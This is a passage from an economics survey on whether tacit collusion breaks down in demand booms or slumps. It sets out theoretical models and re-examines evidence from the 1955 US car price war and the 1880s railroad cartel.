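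The boom is still the harder state for collusion in every row. With only two levels of demand, a boom can last or end but cannot become stronger, so firms in a boom expect demand to be lower on average later. With more than two levels, collusion can fail at a middling level of demand before it fails at a higher one. For example, two firms would need a discount factor of 0.6 to hold the monopoly price when profit is $150 and about to fall to $100 for good, but only 0.5 when profit is $200 and certain to stay there.

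*Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms* (Kandori, 1991) finds that the price still moves against demand under this kind of persistence, as Rotemberg and Saloner found for independent shocks, if the discount factor and the number of firms satisfy a certain relationship. *Kandori (1991)* (2005), a reader's summary of the article, describes two situations in which this happens.

In one case, the discount factor is barely above 1 − 1/N, the minimum for any collusion among N firms. Collusion is then so hard to sustain that the firms must hold the industry's profit in every state down to what a monopolist would earn in the worst state. The last row of the price table shows the limit of this case, a discount factor of 0.50, where the industry earns $100 in every phase and the price falls as the number of buyers rises. Since the firms expect the same profit whatever demand does, a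 forecast of demand doesn't change what a firm would lose by cheating.

In the other situation, the firms are extremely patient but also very numerous. The discount factor δ approaches 1 while (1 − δ)N stays constant. Suppose 80 firms with a discount factor of 0.99 share the industry that earns $100 in slumps and $200 in booms. A firm that cheats in a boom gains $197.50. If shocks are independent, it loses about $186 in future profit, so the monopoly price cannot hold. An 80 percent chance that the boom lasts adds less than a dollar to this loss. A firm that gives real weight to the next several hundred periods cares mostly about average demand over the long run, and today's demand is almost no help in predicting that. Knittel and Lepore also trace Kandori's result mainly to the fact that the odds of strong and weak demand settle into a stable long-run pattern whatever the state today.

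Later papers differ on how widely this result applies. Bernhardt and Rastad write that Kandori extends the essence of Rotemberg and Saloner's finding to correlated demand, and explain that the gain from cheating is more sensitive to current conditions than the future loss. Khan and Strathearn write that the finding survives "under special conditions". The second description seems fairer. Persistence in demand does little to help cartels whose firms are barely patient enough to collude, or industries with very many patient firms. For two firms somewhat more patient than collusion requires, it can remove the need to cut prices in a boom, as in the example with a discount factor of 0.55.

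### Growth that tends to persist

In Kandori's setting, demand eventually returns to its usual pattern, so firms in a strong boom generally expect demand to fall. But if fast growth tends to continue, a boom suggests that demand will rise further. In *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger study this possibility with a model in which demand alternates at random between phases of fast and slow growth. The effect on collusion depends on whether growth in one period helps predict growth in the next.

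They find that if growth rates are positively correlated over time, so that fast growth tends to follow fast growth, the highest prices firms can sustain are weakly procyclical, meaning that the price in a boom is at least as high as in a recession. If growth rates are negatively correlated, so that slow growth tends to follow fast growth, prices are weakly countercyclical.

Knittel and Lepore point out that the firms in this model charge one price in all booms and another in all recessions, whatever the level of demand. This is because a change in demand multiplies the quantity buyers want at every price by the same factor. The size of the market therefore cancels out of the comparison, as it does in the basic game, and only the expected growth rate affects it.

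For example, suppose two firms have a discount factor of 0.52 and the number of buyers either grows or shrinks by 20 percent in each period. The monopoly price is again $10. If growth and decline each have an 80 percent chance of continuing, the firms can charge $10 while the market is growing but only $6.14 while it is shrinking. If each has only a 20 percent chance of continuing, they can charge $10 after a decline but only $7.46 after growth.

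Bagwell and Staiger also find that the gap between boom and recession prices widens when booms are expected to be shorter or recessions longer. In the example with an 80 percent chance of continuing, each phase lasts five periods on average, and the price is $10 in booms and $6.14 in recessions. If booms last only four periods on average, the recession price drops to $5.77. If booms still last five but recessions last ten, it drops to $3.22. The boom price stays at $10 in both cases. Both changes reduce the future profits that a firm in a recession can expect, so the other firm's threat to retaliate deters it less.

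Rotemberg and Saloner's mechanism also operates in Bagwell and Staiger's model, through temporary shocks within a longer boom or recession. A single large order raises the gain from cheating today without changing the forecast for later years, so the cartel has to lower its price while the order is up for bidding, whether the industry is in a boom or a recession. The same cartel could therefore charge more in good years than in bad ones and still cut its price in its busiest months. Its prices would look procyclical in annual data but might look countercyclical in monthly data.

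### Today's prize and the prize expected later

All of these models use the same condition. With N firms and no profits after a breakdown, collusion at the monopoly price holds today if

(N − 1) × π(today) ≤ δ × π(next period) + δ² × π(the period after) + …

where the profits on the right are the ones that the firms expect. The models differ in what firms believe about the right-hand side. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms always expect the average. Haltiwanger and Harrington's know every later value. In Kandori's model firms expect demand to return gradually to its usual pattern, and in Bagwell and Staiger's they extrapolate from recent growth.

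The same idea appears in models of the whole economy. *Endogenous Firm Competition and Cyclicality of Markups* (2018) shows that the markups of tacitly colluding firms depend, to a first approximation, on the present value of all expected output growth. If output jumps in a boom and then only declines, firms expect growth only in recessions, which is when collusion should be strongest. But output can also follow a hump-shaped path after a shock, rising for some time before it falls back. Firms early in such a boom still expect growth, and the paper notes that this changes how markups move over the cycle.

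Suppose two firms have been splitting a profit of $100 per period equally, and the monopoly profit doubles to $200. Each firm could now gain $100 by cheating, whatever happens next. If both expect the profit to drop back to $100 after one period and stay there, they need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep colluding at the monopoly price. If they expect it to stay at $200, they need 0.5, the same as before the jump. If they expect it to rise to $300 in the next period and stay there, they need only 0.4, so collusion is easier to sustain than before. Each firm must meet the condition under its own forecast, so if their forecasts differ, the firm that expects lower future profits has the stronger reason to cheat.

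## Why slumps may still be the weak point

Most of the models so far assume that firms can see how strong demand is, that any firm could serve the whole market, that firms care only about total profit, and that the discount factor never changes. If any one of these assumptions fails, collusion can become weakest when demand is low.

### Hidden demand

The best-known model of this kind is in Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Firms see the market price but not demand or each other's output, so a low price could mean weak demand or a rival's overproduction. They agree on a trigger price, and each produces its restricted share as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to collusion.

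A firm that considers producing a little more than its share compares the extra profit today with the extra risk of setting off a price war. Let g be its expected profit in a collusive period, d its expected profit in a competitive one, and F the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a collusive period. If collusion resumes T periods after the trigger, the arrangement is worth

(g − d) / (1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F) + d / (1 − δ)

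to the firm. Overproduction raises g and also raises F. The firms must choose the trigger price, the length of the war and the restricted output so that these two effects cancel out for a small increase in output.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the firms must go through with price wars even when neither has cheated. Two firms set prices and have no costs. In nine periods out of ten the industry can earn $100 at the monopoly price, and in the tenth no buyers come. Each firm sees only its own sales, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival undercut it or there were no buyers. The discount factor is 0.9. After any period in which a firm sells nothing, both firms price at cost for a while.

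If a price war lasts one period, collusion is worth $413 to each firm, but a firm that undercuts can expect $424, so each would cheat. With a two-period war, collusion is worth $384 and cheating only $370, so neither would cheat. If the firms could see demand, they would never need a war, and collusion would be worth $450 to each. A permanent war would also deter cheating, but collusion would then be worth only $237, because sooner or later a slump would end it for good. The firms do best with the shortest war that deters cheating. In this example they spend two periods out of every twelve at war on average, although neither ever cheats.

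Each firm takes part in a price war even though it knows that the other hasn't cheated, because while one firm competes, the other can do no better than to compete too.

Longer or more frequent slumps make collusion harder to sustain. If buyers stay away in three periods out of ten, a price war has to last four periods to deter cheating, and if they stay away half the time, no price war is long enough.

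In Green and Porter's model, a slump sets off a price war only if firms cannot observe demand and did not expect the slump. Green and Porter mention that firms could monitor a price corrected for predictable changes in demand. A hotel cartel that did this would start a price war only in winters that were worse than usual. The length of a price war is fixed in advance, so it can continue after demand recovers. An economist who found competitive prices in a period of good demand could therefore wrongly conclude that the boom had caused them.

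Green and Porter limit their model to industries that are stable over time, where firms compete only on quantity and all watch the same public information, which must be an imperfect guide to what rivals are doing. They exclude markets with a few publicly announced transactions, such as contracts awarded by sealed bid, because everyone would know who had undercut. One large order is most likely to break a cartel in these excluded markets, so hidden demand and the temptation of a large order will seldom threaten collusion in the same industry.

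Small changes in demand may not disrupt collusion, even when firms cannot see them. Garrod and Olczak find that firms with limited capacity can detect cheating perfectly if fluctuations in demand are small enough, and that punishments occur only when they are larger. If demand alone never moves a firm's sales by more than 10 percent, a fall of 40 percent must mean that a rival cheated.

Green and Porter also drew a lesson for antitrust policy. If they are right, recurring price wars may keep a cartel going. Many people had taken such wars as a sign that firms kept trying to form a cartel and failing, and so saw no need for the authorities to step in.

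### Idle capacity

Capacity limits make cheating less tempting in a boom, as the example with 12-unit plants showed. In a slump, a firm has the spare capacity to serve the customers it wins by undercutting, so idle capacity is the most natural defense of Scherer's view.

Staiger and Wolak (1992), in *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty*, added capacity to Rotemberg and Saloner's model. In each period, firms choose their capacities before they know demand, then set prices after seeing demand and each other's capacities. Demand shocks are still independent. In their abstract, they support the conventional view that low demand causes collusive pricing to break down by creating excess capacity. A little excess capacity can lead to a mild price war with stable market shares, and a lot can lead to a severe one in which market shares shift.

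Later papers describe this result in different ways. Knittel and Lepore give the same account as Staiger and Wolak's abstract. Bernhardt and Rastad write that Staiger and Wolak predict price wars at intermediate levels of demand and safer collusion when demand is high or low, and call this seemingly inconsistent with the evidence. The abstract, which is the better guide to what Staiger and Wolak claimed, mentions no such middle range and links deeper price wars to more idle capacity.

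Collusion could be weakest at an intermediate level of demand because the gain from cheating can be largest there. Suppose each of two firms can make 12 units and the monopoly price is $10. If buyers want 24 units, both plants are full and neither firm gains by cheating. If they want 20, each firm sells 10, and a firm that cheats gains $20 by selling two more. The gain is largest, at $60, when buyers want 12 units, because one firm then has just enough capacity to serve them all. If they want only 4 units, the gain falls to $20. Demand of 12 units leaves half the industry's capacity idle, so one author could reasonably call it low and another intermediate.

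This calculation leaves out the effect of capacity on punishment. Shocks are independent in Staiger and Wolak's model, so the future loss from cheating is the same in every state. Fabra argues that the omitted effect is equally important, and adds capacity limits to Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, in which the cycle is foreseeable.

When rivals punish a cheat by selling at cost, they can sell only as much as they can make, so the cheat can still charge the remaining buyers a high price. In a boom there are many such buyers, so the punishment does the cheat little harm.

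The four-phase cycle shows the size of the effect. At the monopoly price of $10, buyers want 10 units in the trough, 15 in the rising phase, 20 at the peak and 15 in the falling phase. Each firm can make at most 12 units, at no cost. If one firm cheats, then in every later period the other sells its 12 units at cost to the buyers who value the good most. The table gives each firm's profit per period.

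| Phase | Profit if colluding | Profit if punished | Loss per punished period | One-period gain from cheating | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | $50 | $16 | $34 | $50 | 0.73 |
| Rising | $75 | $54 | $21 | $45 | 0.72 |
| Peak | $100 | $96 | $4 | $20 | 0.46 |
| Falling | $75 | $54 | $21 | $45 | 0.66 |

With limited capacity, a punished firm loses $34 in the trough but only $4 at the peak. A firm that cheats while demand is rising therefore faces its mildest punishment first, which makes collusion harder to sustain when demand is rising than when it is falling. With unlimited capacity, collusion was harder to sustain when demand was falling, and hardest at the peak, where the critical discount factor was 0.59.

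Fabra proves this for any cycle with a single peak. The weak point lies in the boom when capacity is below a certain threshold and in the recession when it is above. In the two-firm example, the weak point moves away from the peak when each firm's capacity drops below about 18 units. In Fabra's numerical solutions, where a monopolist would sell between 80 and 100 units over the cycle, the threshold was about 45 units per firm when demand grew by the same number of units at every price, and between 57 and 81 when it grew by the same percentage.

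Fabra concludes that tight capacity makes collusion harder in booms, but "boom" here means any period from the trough until just before the peak, whatever the level of demand. Fabra notes that with tight capacity, collusion can be weakest at the trough, just before the peak, or anywhere in between. In the example, it is weakest at the trough, when demand is lowest, and by far the most secure at the peak. The conclusion therefore does not support Rotemberg and Saloner in this case.

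Fabra takes capacity as given, but firms decide how much to build. In Knittel and Lepore's model, two firms choose their capacities once and then set prices over a foreseeable demand cycle. Their choices depend on the price of capacity.

If capacity is cheap, the firms build more than they need, because spare capacity makes the threat of a price war stronger. Prices then behave much as they do in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, and at the same level of demand they are generally higher when demand is rising than when it is falling.

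If capacity is expensive, holding it idle just to threaten a rival costs too much, so firms build little. This limits what a cheating firm could gain at peak demand but also weakens the punishment there. At the same level of demand, prices are then generally lower when demand is rising than when it is falling. In Knittel and Lepore's numerical examples with high capacity costs, prices stay high when demand is strongest, and severe price wars can break out when it is weakest, a pattern close to the one Scherer described. In their introduction, they also write that as capacity becomes more expensive, severe price wars are possible only at higher and higher levels of demand, which seems inconsistent with those examples.

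When capacity costs are intermediate, the pattern can change within a single cycle. For most discount factors, when demand is low, firms in Knittel and Lepore's model charge more if demand is rising than if it is falling. The reverse is true when demand is high.

The results hold even if firms can change their capacity, as long as changing it takes enough time and each change has some fixed cost. Knittel and Lepore give the example of electricity, where demand cycles every day but new capacity can take more than 18 months to add.

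This makes comparing prices when demand is rising and falling a less reliable test of collusion. An economist who finds lower prices when demand is rising might wrongly reject collusion if the firms are colluding but capacity is expensive. The economist would need to know how tight capacity is, or what it costs to build, before deciding which pattern to look for.

A firm may also refuse to join the cartel. *Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints* criticizes models like these for asking whether members would keep to the rules but not whether firms would want to be members. A firm outside the cartel can sell at nearly the cartel's price without restricting its own output, which is worth more to a firm with a lot of idle plant. The paper concludes that large cartels cannot last through periods of low demand and high excess capacity. This is closer to a full breakdown than the outcomes in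 the other arguments, because firms leave the cartel instead of adjusting its price.

### The need for cash

As explained in the discussion of Scherer's view, a fixed cost doesn't change what a profit-maximizing firm gains by cheating. Bernhardt and Rastad asked when fixed costs would matter. They had in mind cartels of countries, such as OPEC, whose governments care about how the revenue benefits their citizens.

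Two countries sell the same good. The price is θ − Q, where Q is total output and θ is the strength of demand, which varies independently from one period to the next. Each unit costs nothing to produce, but each country pays a fixed cost c per period. A country with profit π gets a benefit of π^α, where α is between 0 and 1. When α is 1, the country cares only about profit. When α is lower, it is risk averse, and an extra dollar is worth more to it when its profit is low.

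If the two countries share the monopoly output equally, each produces θ/4 units and earns θ²/8 before the fixed cost. A country that cheats does best by producing 3θ/8 units, which earns it 9θ²/64. The incentive to cheat is the difference in benefit:

h(θ) = (9θ²/64 − c)^α − (θ²/8 − c)^α.

Bernhardt and Rastad plot this curve for α = 1/3 and c = 1/9, and in their other examples demand ranges from 1 to 5. The table gives the formula's value at three points in that range. The last two columns each leave out a different ingredient.

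| Demand θ | Profit if loyal | Profit if cheating | Incentive to cheat | With no fixed cost | With no risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 1.6 (middle) | 0.209 | 0.249 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| 5 (high) | 3.014 | 3.405 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.391 |

With both ingredients, the incentive to cheat is U-shaped in demand and is lowest when demand is about 1.59. Without either one, it rises with demand, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model.

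Risk aversion alone does not make slumps the weak point because cheating raises a country's revenue by one eighth at every level of demand. With no fixed cost, profit also rises by one eighth. A country that earns more benefits more from the same percentage increase, so the incentive to cheat still grows with demand, though more slowly than it would without risk aversion. Without risk aversion, the fixed cost cancels out of the gain from cheating.

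When both are present, the fixed cost uses up most of the revenue in a slump. At a demand of 1, the extra revenue from cheating is small, but it more than doubles what the country has left after paying the fixed cost. At a demand of 5, the fixed cost is a minor expense, and the dollar size of the gain matters most.

Because demand shocks are independent, the future loss from cheating is the same in every period. If that loss is 0.05, the cartel can hold the monopoly output at a demand of 1.6, but at 1 or 5 it has to produce more to make cheating less attractive. Collusion also weakens faster when demand falls than when it rises. A fall from 1.6 to 1 raises the incentive to cheat from 0.036 to 0.069, while a rise of the same size, to 2.2, raises it only to 0.038.

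The U shape requires a large fixed cost. The example uses the highest value the model allows, at which two competing countries would have nothing left after paying it in the worst slump. With the same degree of risk aversion, the incentive to cheat falls with demand at the low end only if the fixed cost exceeds about 35 percent of a loyal member's revenue in the worst slump. Risk aversion can vary much more. With a fixed cost of 1/9 and demand between 1 and 5, the U shape appears for any α between about 0.03 and 0.84.

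The countries in the model also cannot save or borrow. A government with a large reserve fund could cover a bad year without cheating, so the argument is weaker for Saudi Arabia than for a poorer exporter in debt. Among companies, the argument fits those close to default. Bernhardt and Rastad cite a 2002 study by Busse, who found that financially troubled airlines started price wars on their own.

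Bernhardt and Rastad find that when cartel members have higher fixed costs or are more risk averse, collusion becomes harder in slumps but easier in booms, unless the change moves the incentive to cheat in the same direction in every state. A country that could barely pay its bills during a price war is more afraid of one, and in a boom this fear outweighs the extra temptation to cheat.

This suggests that a cartel with unequal members should give those with a greater need for cash a larger share of output in slumps, when they are most tempted to cheat, and a smaller share in booms. Bernhardt and Rastad compare OPEC members' shares of production with the previous year's oil price from 1965 to 2009. After years of high prices, Saudi Arabia's share tended to be larger and Venezuela's smaller. Saudi Arabia's non-oil exports were $1,789 per person, compared with $127 for Venezuela. Bernhardt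 and Rastad call any explanation of the pattern speculative. A large producer with spare wells might also adjust its output for other reasons.

### Interest rates

Demand need not change at all for collusion to weaken, since a rise in interest rates can be enough. Dal Bó studied this case.

Suppose two firms share a monopoly profit of $100 per period, and the discount factor is 0.7 or 0.4 with equal probability in each period. If the discount factor were always at its average of 0.55, the firms could charge the monopoly price all the time. Because it fluctuates, a firm that cheats when it is 0.4 gains $50 and gives up future profits worth only $44. The firms therefore have to lower their price in those periods until the industry earns $80. If buyers want 20 − p units, the price drops from $10 to about $5.50. In the other periods the firms are more patient than they need to be, but they can't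 earn more than the monopoly profit to make up for the loss. Volatility therefore reduces collusive prices even when the average discount factor stays the same.

Whether this makes collusion more fragile in booms or in slumps depends on when borrowing is expensive for the firms. If a central bank raises rates to cool a boom, collusion weakens near the peak. In a slump the official rate may fall while lenders charge weak companies more or refuse them altogether. The risk of closing has the same effect as a higher rate. A firm with a discount factor of 0.55 and a one in ten chance of going out of business each period acts as if its factor were 0.495, just below the 0.5 that each firm needs when two split the profit equally. One such firm is enough to end the collusion, but a more patient rival could prevent this by giving it a slightly larger share, about 50.5 percent.

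### The models side by side

The table lists the models from this section and the previous two. "Weakest" means the point at which the firms would first have to cut their price, raise their output or start a price war.

| Model | What firms observe | When collusion is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Rotemberg and Saloner | Today's demand, which does not help predict later demand | When demand is high |
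| Haltiwanger and Harrington | The whole demand cycle | At the peak or during the decline |
| Kandori | Today's demand, which helps predict later demand | When demand is high, if firms are barely patient enough to collude or are very patient and very numerous |
| Bagwell and Staiger | Whether growth is fast or slow, and any temporary surge in demand | During slow growth if growth tends to persist, during fast growth if it tends to reverse, and during temporary surges in either case |
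| Green and Porter | The market price, but not demand or rivals' output | After demand is unexpectedly low |
| Staiger and Wolak | Today's demand and every firm's capacity | When demand is low and much capacity is idle |
| Fabra | The whole demand cycle, with fixed capacities | At the peak or during the decline if capacity is ample; before the peak, possibly at the trough, if it is tight |
| Knittel and Lepore | The whole demand cycle, with capacities the firms chose in advance | For equal demand, generally while it is falling if capacity is cheap and while it is rising if capacity is expensive |
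| Bernhardt and Rastad | Today's demand, which does not help predict later demand | When demand is very low or very high, if members are risk averse and have large fixed costs |
| Dal Bó | Today's interest rate | When the interest rate is high |

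## Two price wars examined closely

Rotemberg and Saloner supported their model with two cases, the American car industry in 1955 and the railroads that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. They argued that in both cases firms stopped colluding when demand was high. Other economists have since reexamined the data on both.

### The 1955 model year

American carmakers built 7.94 million cars in the 1955 model year, which began in the autumn of 1954. They had built 5.51 million the year before, and they built 5.80 million the year after. The price of a new car relative to other consumer prices fell by about 4 percent in 1955 and rose by about 2 percent in 1956. Stronger demand alone does not explain the 1955 jump in output, because it should have raised prices or at least held them steady. Buyers also shifted toward smaller, cheaper cars for that one year. The economist Paul Samuelson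 used to tell his students that he would fail any econometrics paper that claimed to explain all this, and standard models of car demand could not account for it.

In *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry*, Bresnahan (1987) proposes that the carmakers colluded tacitly in 1954 and 1956 but competed in 1955. The combined profits of the five largest companies rose by 74 percent in 1955 and then fell back, which seems to contradict this, but Bresnahan argues that reported profits are a poor guide to margins in this industry. Carmakers spend heavily on plants and designs that last for years, and their accountants spread those costs evenly over time, so any year with high sales looks profitable.

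### Detecting collusion without cost data

Bresnahan had no data on what each car cost to build, so he could not measure margins directly. He relied instead on the fact that some cars had closer rivals than others.

Suppose Ford and General Motors (GM) sell nearly identical small cars. If the two companies compete, each can take most of the other's buyers with a small price cut, so both prices end up close to cost. Collusion would keep both prices well above cost. A large car with no close rival from another company can have a high margin in either case. In the mid-1950s GM built most of the large cars, while GM, Ford and Chrysler all sold small ones. A change from collusion to competition should therefore have lowered the prices of small cars the most.

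A hypothetical market, based on a simplified version of Bresnahan's demand model, shows the size of the effect. Cars differ only in quality. There are 2,000 potential buyers, and the amount they would pay per unit of quality is spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. Each buys the car whose value to them exceeds its price by the most, or no car if none is worth its price. GM sells a small car of quality 1 and a large car of quality 2, and Ford sells a small car of quality 1.1.

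| Car | Unit cost | Price if colluding | Price if competing | Sales if colluding | Sales if competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM small | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,021 | 50 | 227 |
| Ford small | $1,110 | $1,655 | $1,145 | 111 | 394 |
| GM large | $2,300 | $3,150 | $2,623 | 339 | 359 |

When the companies compete, the margins on the small cars shrink to $21 and $35, but GM still makes $323 on each large car. Sales of small cars almost quadruple, while sales of the large car barely change. An economist who does not know the costs, but assumes they rise smoothly with quality, can use the pattern of prices and sales across models to tell the two cases apart.

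Bresnahan applied this idea to the 80 to 85 models on sale each year. He combined each car's weight, length, horsepower, number of cylinders and body type into a quality score, and estimated from the data how much each feature counted. For each year he then calculated what prices and sales would be if all the companies maximized their joint profit, and what they would be if each maximized its own.

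He also tried two cruder models. One treats every car as the product of a separate firm, and the other relates prices to features without any theory of how firms behave. He tested the four models in pairs, assuming that one was true and rejecting it if the other could explain, to a statistically significant degree, what the first left unexplained.

Collusion was the only model that passed every test in 1954 and 1956. In 1955, Bresnahan's tests rejected collusion against all three alternatives but did not reject competition. He estimated each year separately, so the method did not favor competition in the year of high sales. If he assumes that the companies switched from collusion to competition in 1955, his estimates of costs and buyers' tastes are similar in all three years. If he assumes that they colluded throughout, his 1955 estimate of how many buyers share each level of taste falls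 to about a tenth of its value in the neighboring years, and his cost parameter is about ten times as large. Changes that large are hard to believe of a single year.

But the two main models fit almost equally well. In 1954 the collusion model explains 94 percent of the variation in prices and the competition model 91 percent. In 1955 the figures are 92 and 96 percent, and in 1956 they are 96 and 93. The cruder model that relates prices to features explains sales better than either in all three years, yet the tests against it do not reject collusion in 1954 and 1956 or competition in 1955. Bresnahan concludes that most of the tests' power comes from prices.

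The result also depends on the order of the quality scores. In the model, a car competes only with the cars just above and below it in quality, so a small error in the scores can change which companies' cars are neighbors. Bresnahan therefore tried a version that allowed for error in the scores. Competition still fit best in 1955 and collusion in the other two years, but he could not run the formal test on that version. Allowing for the stock of similar used cars did not change the outcome.

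### Whether the boom came first

A price war raises sales, so the high sales of 1955 do not by themselves show that demand was high. Bresnahan separated the two effects by calculating what would have happened if the companies had colluded in 1955 and faced the same buyers. They would have sold 7.1 million cars, at prices about half a percent above the average of the two neighboring years. By this estimate, stronger demand accounts for about 1.4 million of the 2.3 million extra cars, and the price war accounts for about 0.8 million.

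Rotemberg and Saloner, who worked from a 1981 draft of Bresnahan's paper, call 1955 a genuine boom, while Bresnahan calls the economic expansion mild. They use different measures. Rotemberg and Saloner cite national output, which rose 7 percent in 1955 after falling 1 percent in 1954, then grew only 2 percent in 1956. In Bresnahan's figures, real disposable income per person rose about 3 percent in the 1955 model year and slightly faster in 1956, while spending on durable goods other than cars rose 11 percent and then another 6 percent.

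Bresnahan's evidence suggests that the companies were colluding again in 1956, although consumers were better off than in 1955. This is a problem for the idea that general prosperity causes price wars. It is less of a problem for Rotemberg and Saloner's model, in which firms respond to current demand for their own product relative to the demand they expect later. By that measure, demand rose by about a quarter in the 1955 boom.

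Whether an increase of a quarter is enough depends on how long a price war would last. Suppose there are three equal firms, the interest rate is 10 percent a year, and rivals take a year to respond to a price cut. If a price war would last forever, the condition given earlier implies that a boom must raise profit to more than five times its average before the firms have to lower their price. If the firms would return to colluding after three years, 1.24 times the average is enough. An increase of a quarter in sales at an almost unchanged price raises profit by roughly a quarter, so the boom of 1955 was far too small in the first case and just large enough in the second.

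The dates also fit Green and Porter's model, in which weak sales set off a punishment. Car production fell by 10 percent in 1954, and the lower prices came in the following model year. But unlike the firms in that model, the carmakers had a good idea of how much their rivals were selling, because trade journals published monthly production figures. Bresnahan's test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it compares full collusion with full competition, and competitive prices look the same whether the firms are punishing each other, have lowered their prices together to remove the temptation to cheat, or have given up on collusion.

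### Rapson's re-estimation

The economist David Rapson questions whether the carmakers were colluding in the first place. In *Tacit collusion in the 1950's automobile industry?*, he reconstructed Bresnahan's data and estimated a more flexible demand model, called a random coefficients logit. In this model, buyers can differ in how much they care about price and each feature of a car, so a car can lose customers to many others, not only to its two neighbors in quality. Rapson also allowed for the possibility that brands owned by the same company, such as GM's Chevrolet and Pontiac, competed with each other.

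He compared collusion with competition between companies and with competition between brands. He could not reject either form of competition in favor of tacit collusion in any of the three years.

How buyers choose matters because Bresnahan's test depends on competition pushing the prices of similar cars close to cost. If buyers' tastes vary in more ways than a single quality score allows, two similar cars are not such close substitutes, and competing companies can charge well above cost for both. High prices for small cars in 1954 would then no longer be evidence of collusion. Bresnahan himself calls the formulas he chose for costs and quality arbitrary. *The 1955 automobile price war?*, a blog post about the dispute, argues that he needed such assumptions to get an answer from limited data, but that newer methods suggest some of them may be wrong.

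Rapson could not reject competition, but this does not prove that the companies competed, and a flexible model estimated on a small number of cars may be unable to distinguish competition from collusion. If they did compete in all three years, the fall in prices in 1955 needs another explanation, and Bresnahan thought that any explanation based on demand alone would have to be "fairly fancy". Even so, the evidence from cars supports the boom theory only weakly, because collusion can have broken down in 1955 only if the companies were colluding in 1954, and the evidence that they were depends on how one models demand.

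### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

Economists do not have to infer that the railroads colluded. The Joint Executive Committee was a legal cartel that set rates for carrying freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the East Coast between 1880 and 1886. As Ellison (2022) explains in a lecture, its manager hired people to count the railcars leaving Chicago, so members knew how much each railroad carried but not whether it was giving secret discounts. Ships on the Great Lakes offered cheaper transport until the lakes froze in winter. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data to test whether the railroads switched between collusive and competitive pricing, and from his estimates Rotemberg and Saloner took a yearly index of how far the railroads departed from the cartel's rates. They set it beside measures of demand:

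| Year | Departure from cartel rates | Grain shipped by rail (million bushels) | US grain production (1880 = 100) | Days lakes closed, April to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 100 | 35 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 76 | 69 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 100 | 35 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 97 | 58 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 110 | 58 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 111 | 61 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 105 | 50 |

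The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years when the railroads carried the most grain. Rotemberg and Saloner recognize that low rates could have caused the high shipments, so they also look at the harvest and at how long ice closed the lakes to ships. The lakes were closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed for the same length of time in 1883 and 1884, and Rotemberg and Saloner attribute the peace of 1883 to its smaller harvest. But the harvest was smallest in 1881, a year of price war. Matching each harvest with the following year, when much of the grain would have moved, does not solve the problem, because the war of 1884 then follows the small harvest of 1883.

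Yearly totals also hide changes within each year. From 328 weeks of data, Porter estimated that the railroads kept to the cartel's rates for 26 weeks of 1881 and 33 weeks of 1884. Rotemberg and Saloner answer that the wars were seasonal, starting around January of 1881 and 1884. They suspect that the railroads could predict from the thickness of the ice when the lakes would open. If the railroads expected a war later in the year, they had less to lose by cutting rates at once, and shippers who could store grain would have waited for the lower rates anyway. This explanation is plausible, but Rotemberg and Saloner did not test it. It also requires firms to foresee demand, which the firms in their model cannot do.

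Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested the two theories against each other on the weekly data and found "some support" for Green and Porter's. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, Ellison's estimates showed that unexpected changes in demand set off the price wars, with little sign that foreseeable changes did. They repeated the test with a more direct measure of surprise, the gap between the price of grain in New York and the price that traders had expected. Again, surprises made price wars more likely and foreseeable changes did not. A surprise of typical size raised the chance of instability by about 3 percentage points at first and by about 15 over time. However, these surprises were unexpectedly high grain prices, which Mariuzzo and Walsh interpret as a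 boom that the railroads had failed to profit from. Their result therefore supports Green and Porter's claim that uncertainty causes price wars, but not the claim that weak demand triggers them. While the cartel was stable, its margins at a given level of demand were higher when demand was rising than when it was falling, which fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's pattern.

### The limits of single episodes

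One well-documented price war at a time of strong demand is enough to refute the claim that price wars happen only in slumps. A close study of one industry can also test whether firms changed their behavior, which is hard with price data alone. But a single case cannot show that price wars are more common in booms. If the carmakers had been equally likely to start a price war in 1954, 1955 or 1956, there would still have been a one-in-three chance that it would have started in 1955, the boom year.

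Economists may also be more likely to notice price wars that happen in booms. The 1955 model year attracted attention because it was strange for prices to fall while sales were high. A price war in a slump would produce low prices and ordinary sales, which most people would attribute to the slump.

A single case also cannot separate causes that were present at the same time. *The JEC Revisited* notes that the railroads in the cartel carried heavy debts, and argues that indebted firms are less likely to keep to an agreement. A cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. Debt could explain why the railroads' cartel was fragile even if the state of demand determined when each price war began. Testing whether demand itself matters requires an industry that has gone through many booms and slumps, or many industries that have each gone through a few.

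## Prices over the cycle in cement, gasoline, rayon, aluminum and manufacturing at large

Both sides of the dispute over booms and slumps have used cement as evidence. Scherer cited it as an example of price cutting in slumps, and Rotemberg and Saloner tested it for that reason. They were unconvinced by his other two examples, rayon and steel. For rayon, Scherer relied on a 1952 study that mainly showed the dollar price falling during the Great Depression, when most prices fell. He conceded that steel producers had avoided widespread price cuts better than cement or rayon producers, even between 1958 and 1962, when steel producers used less than 65 percent of their capacity.

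### Cement

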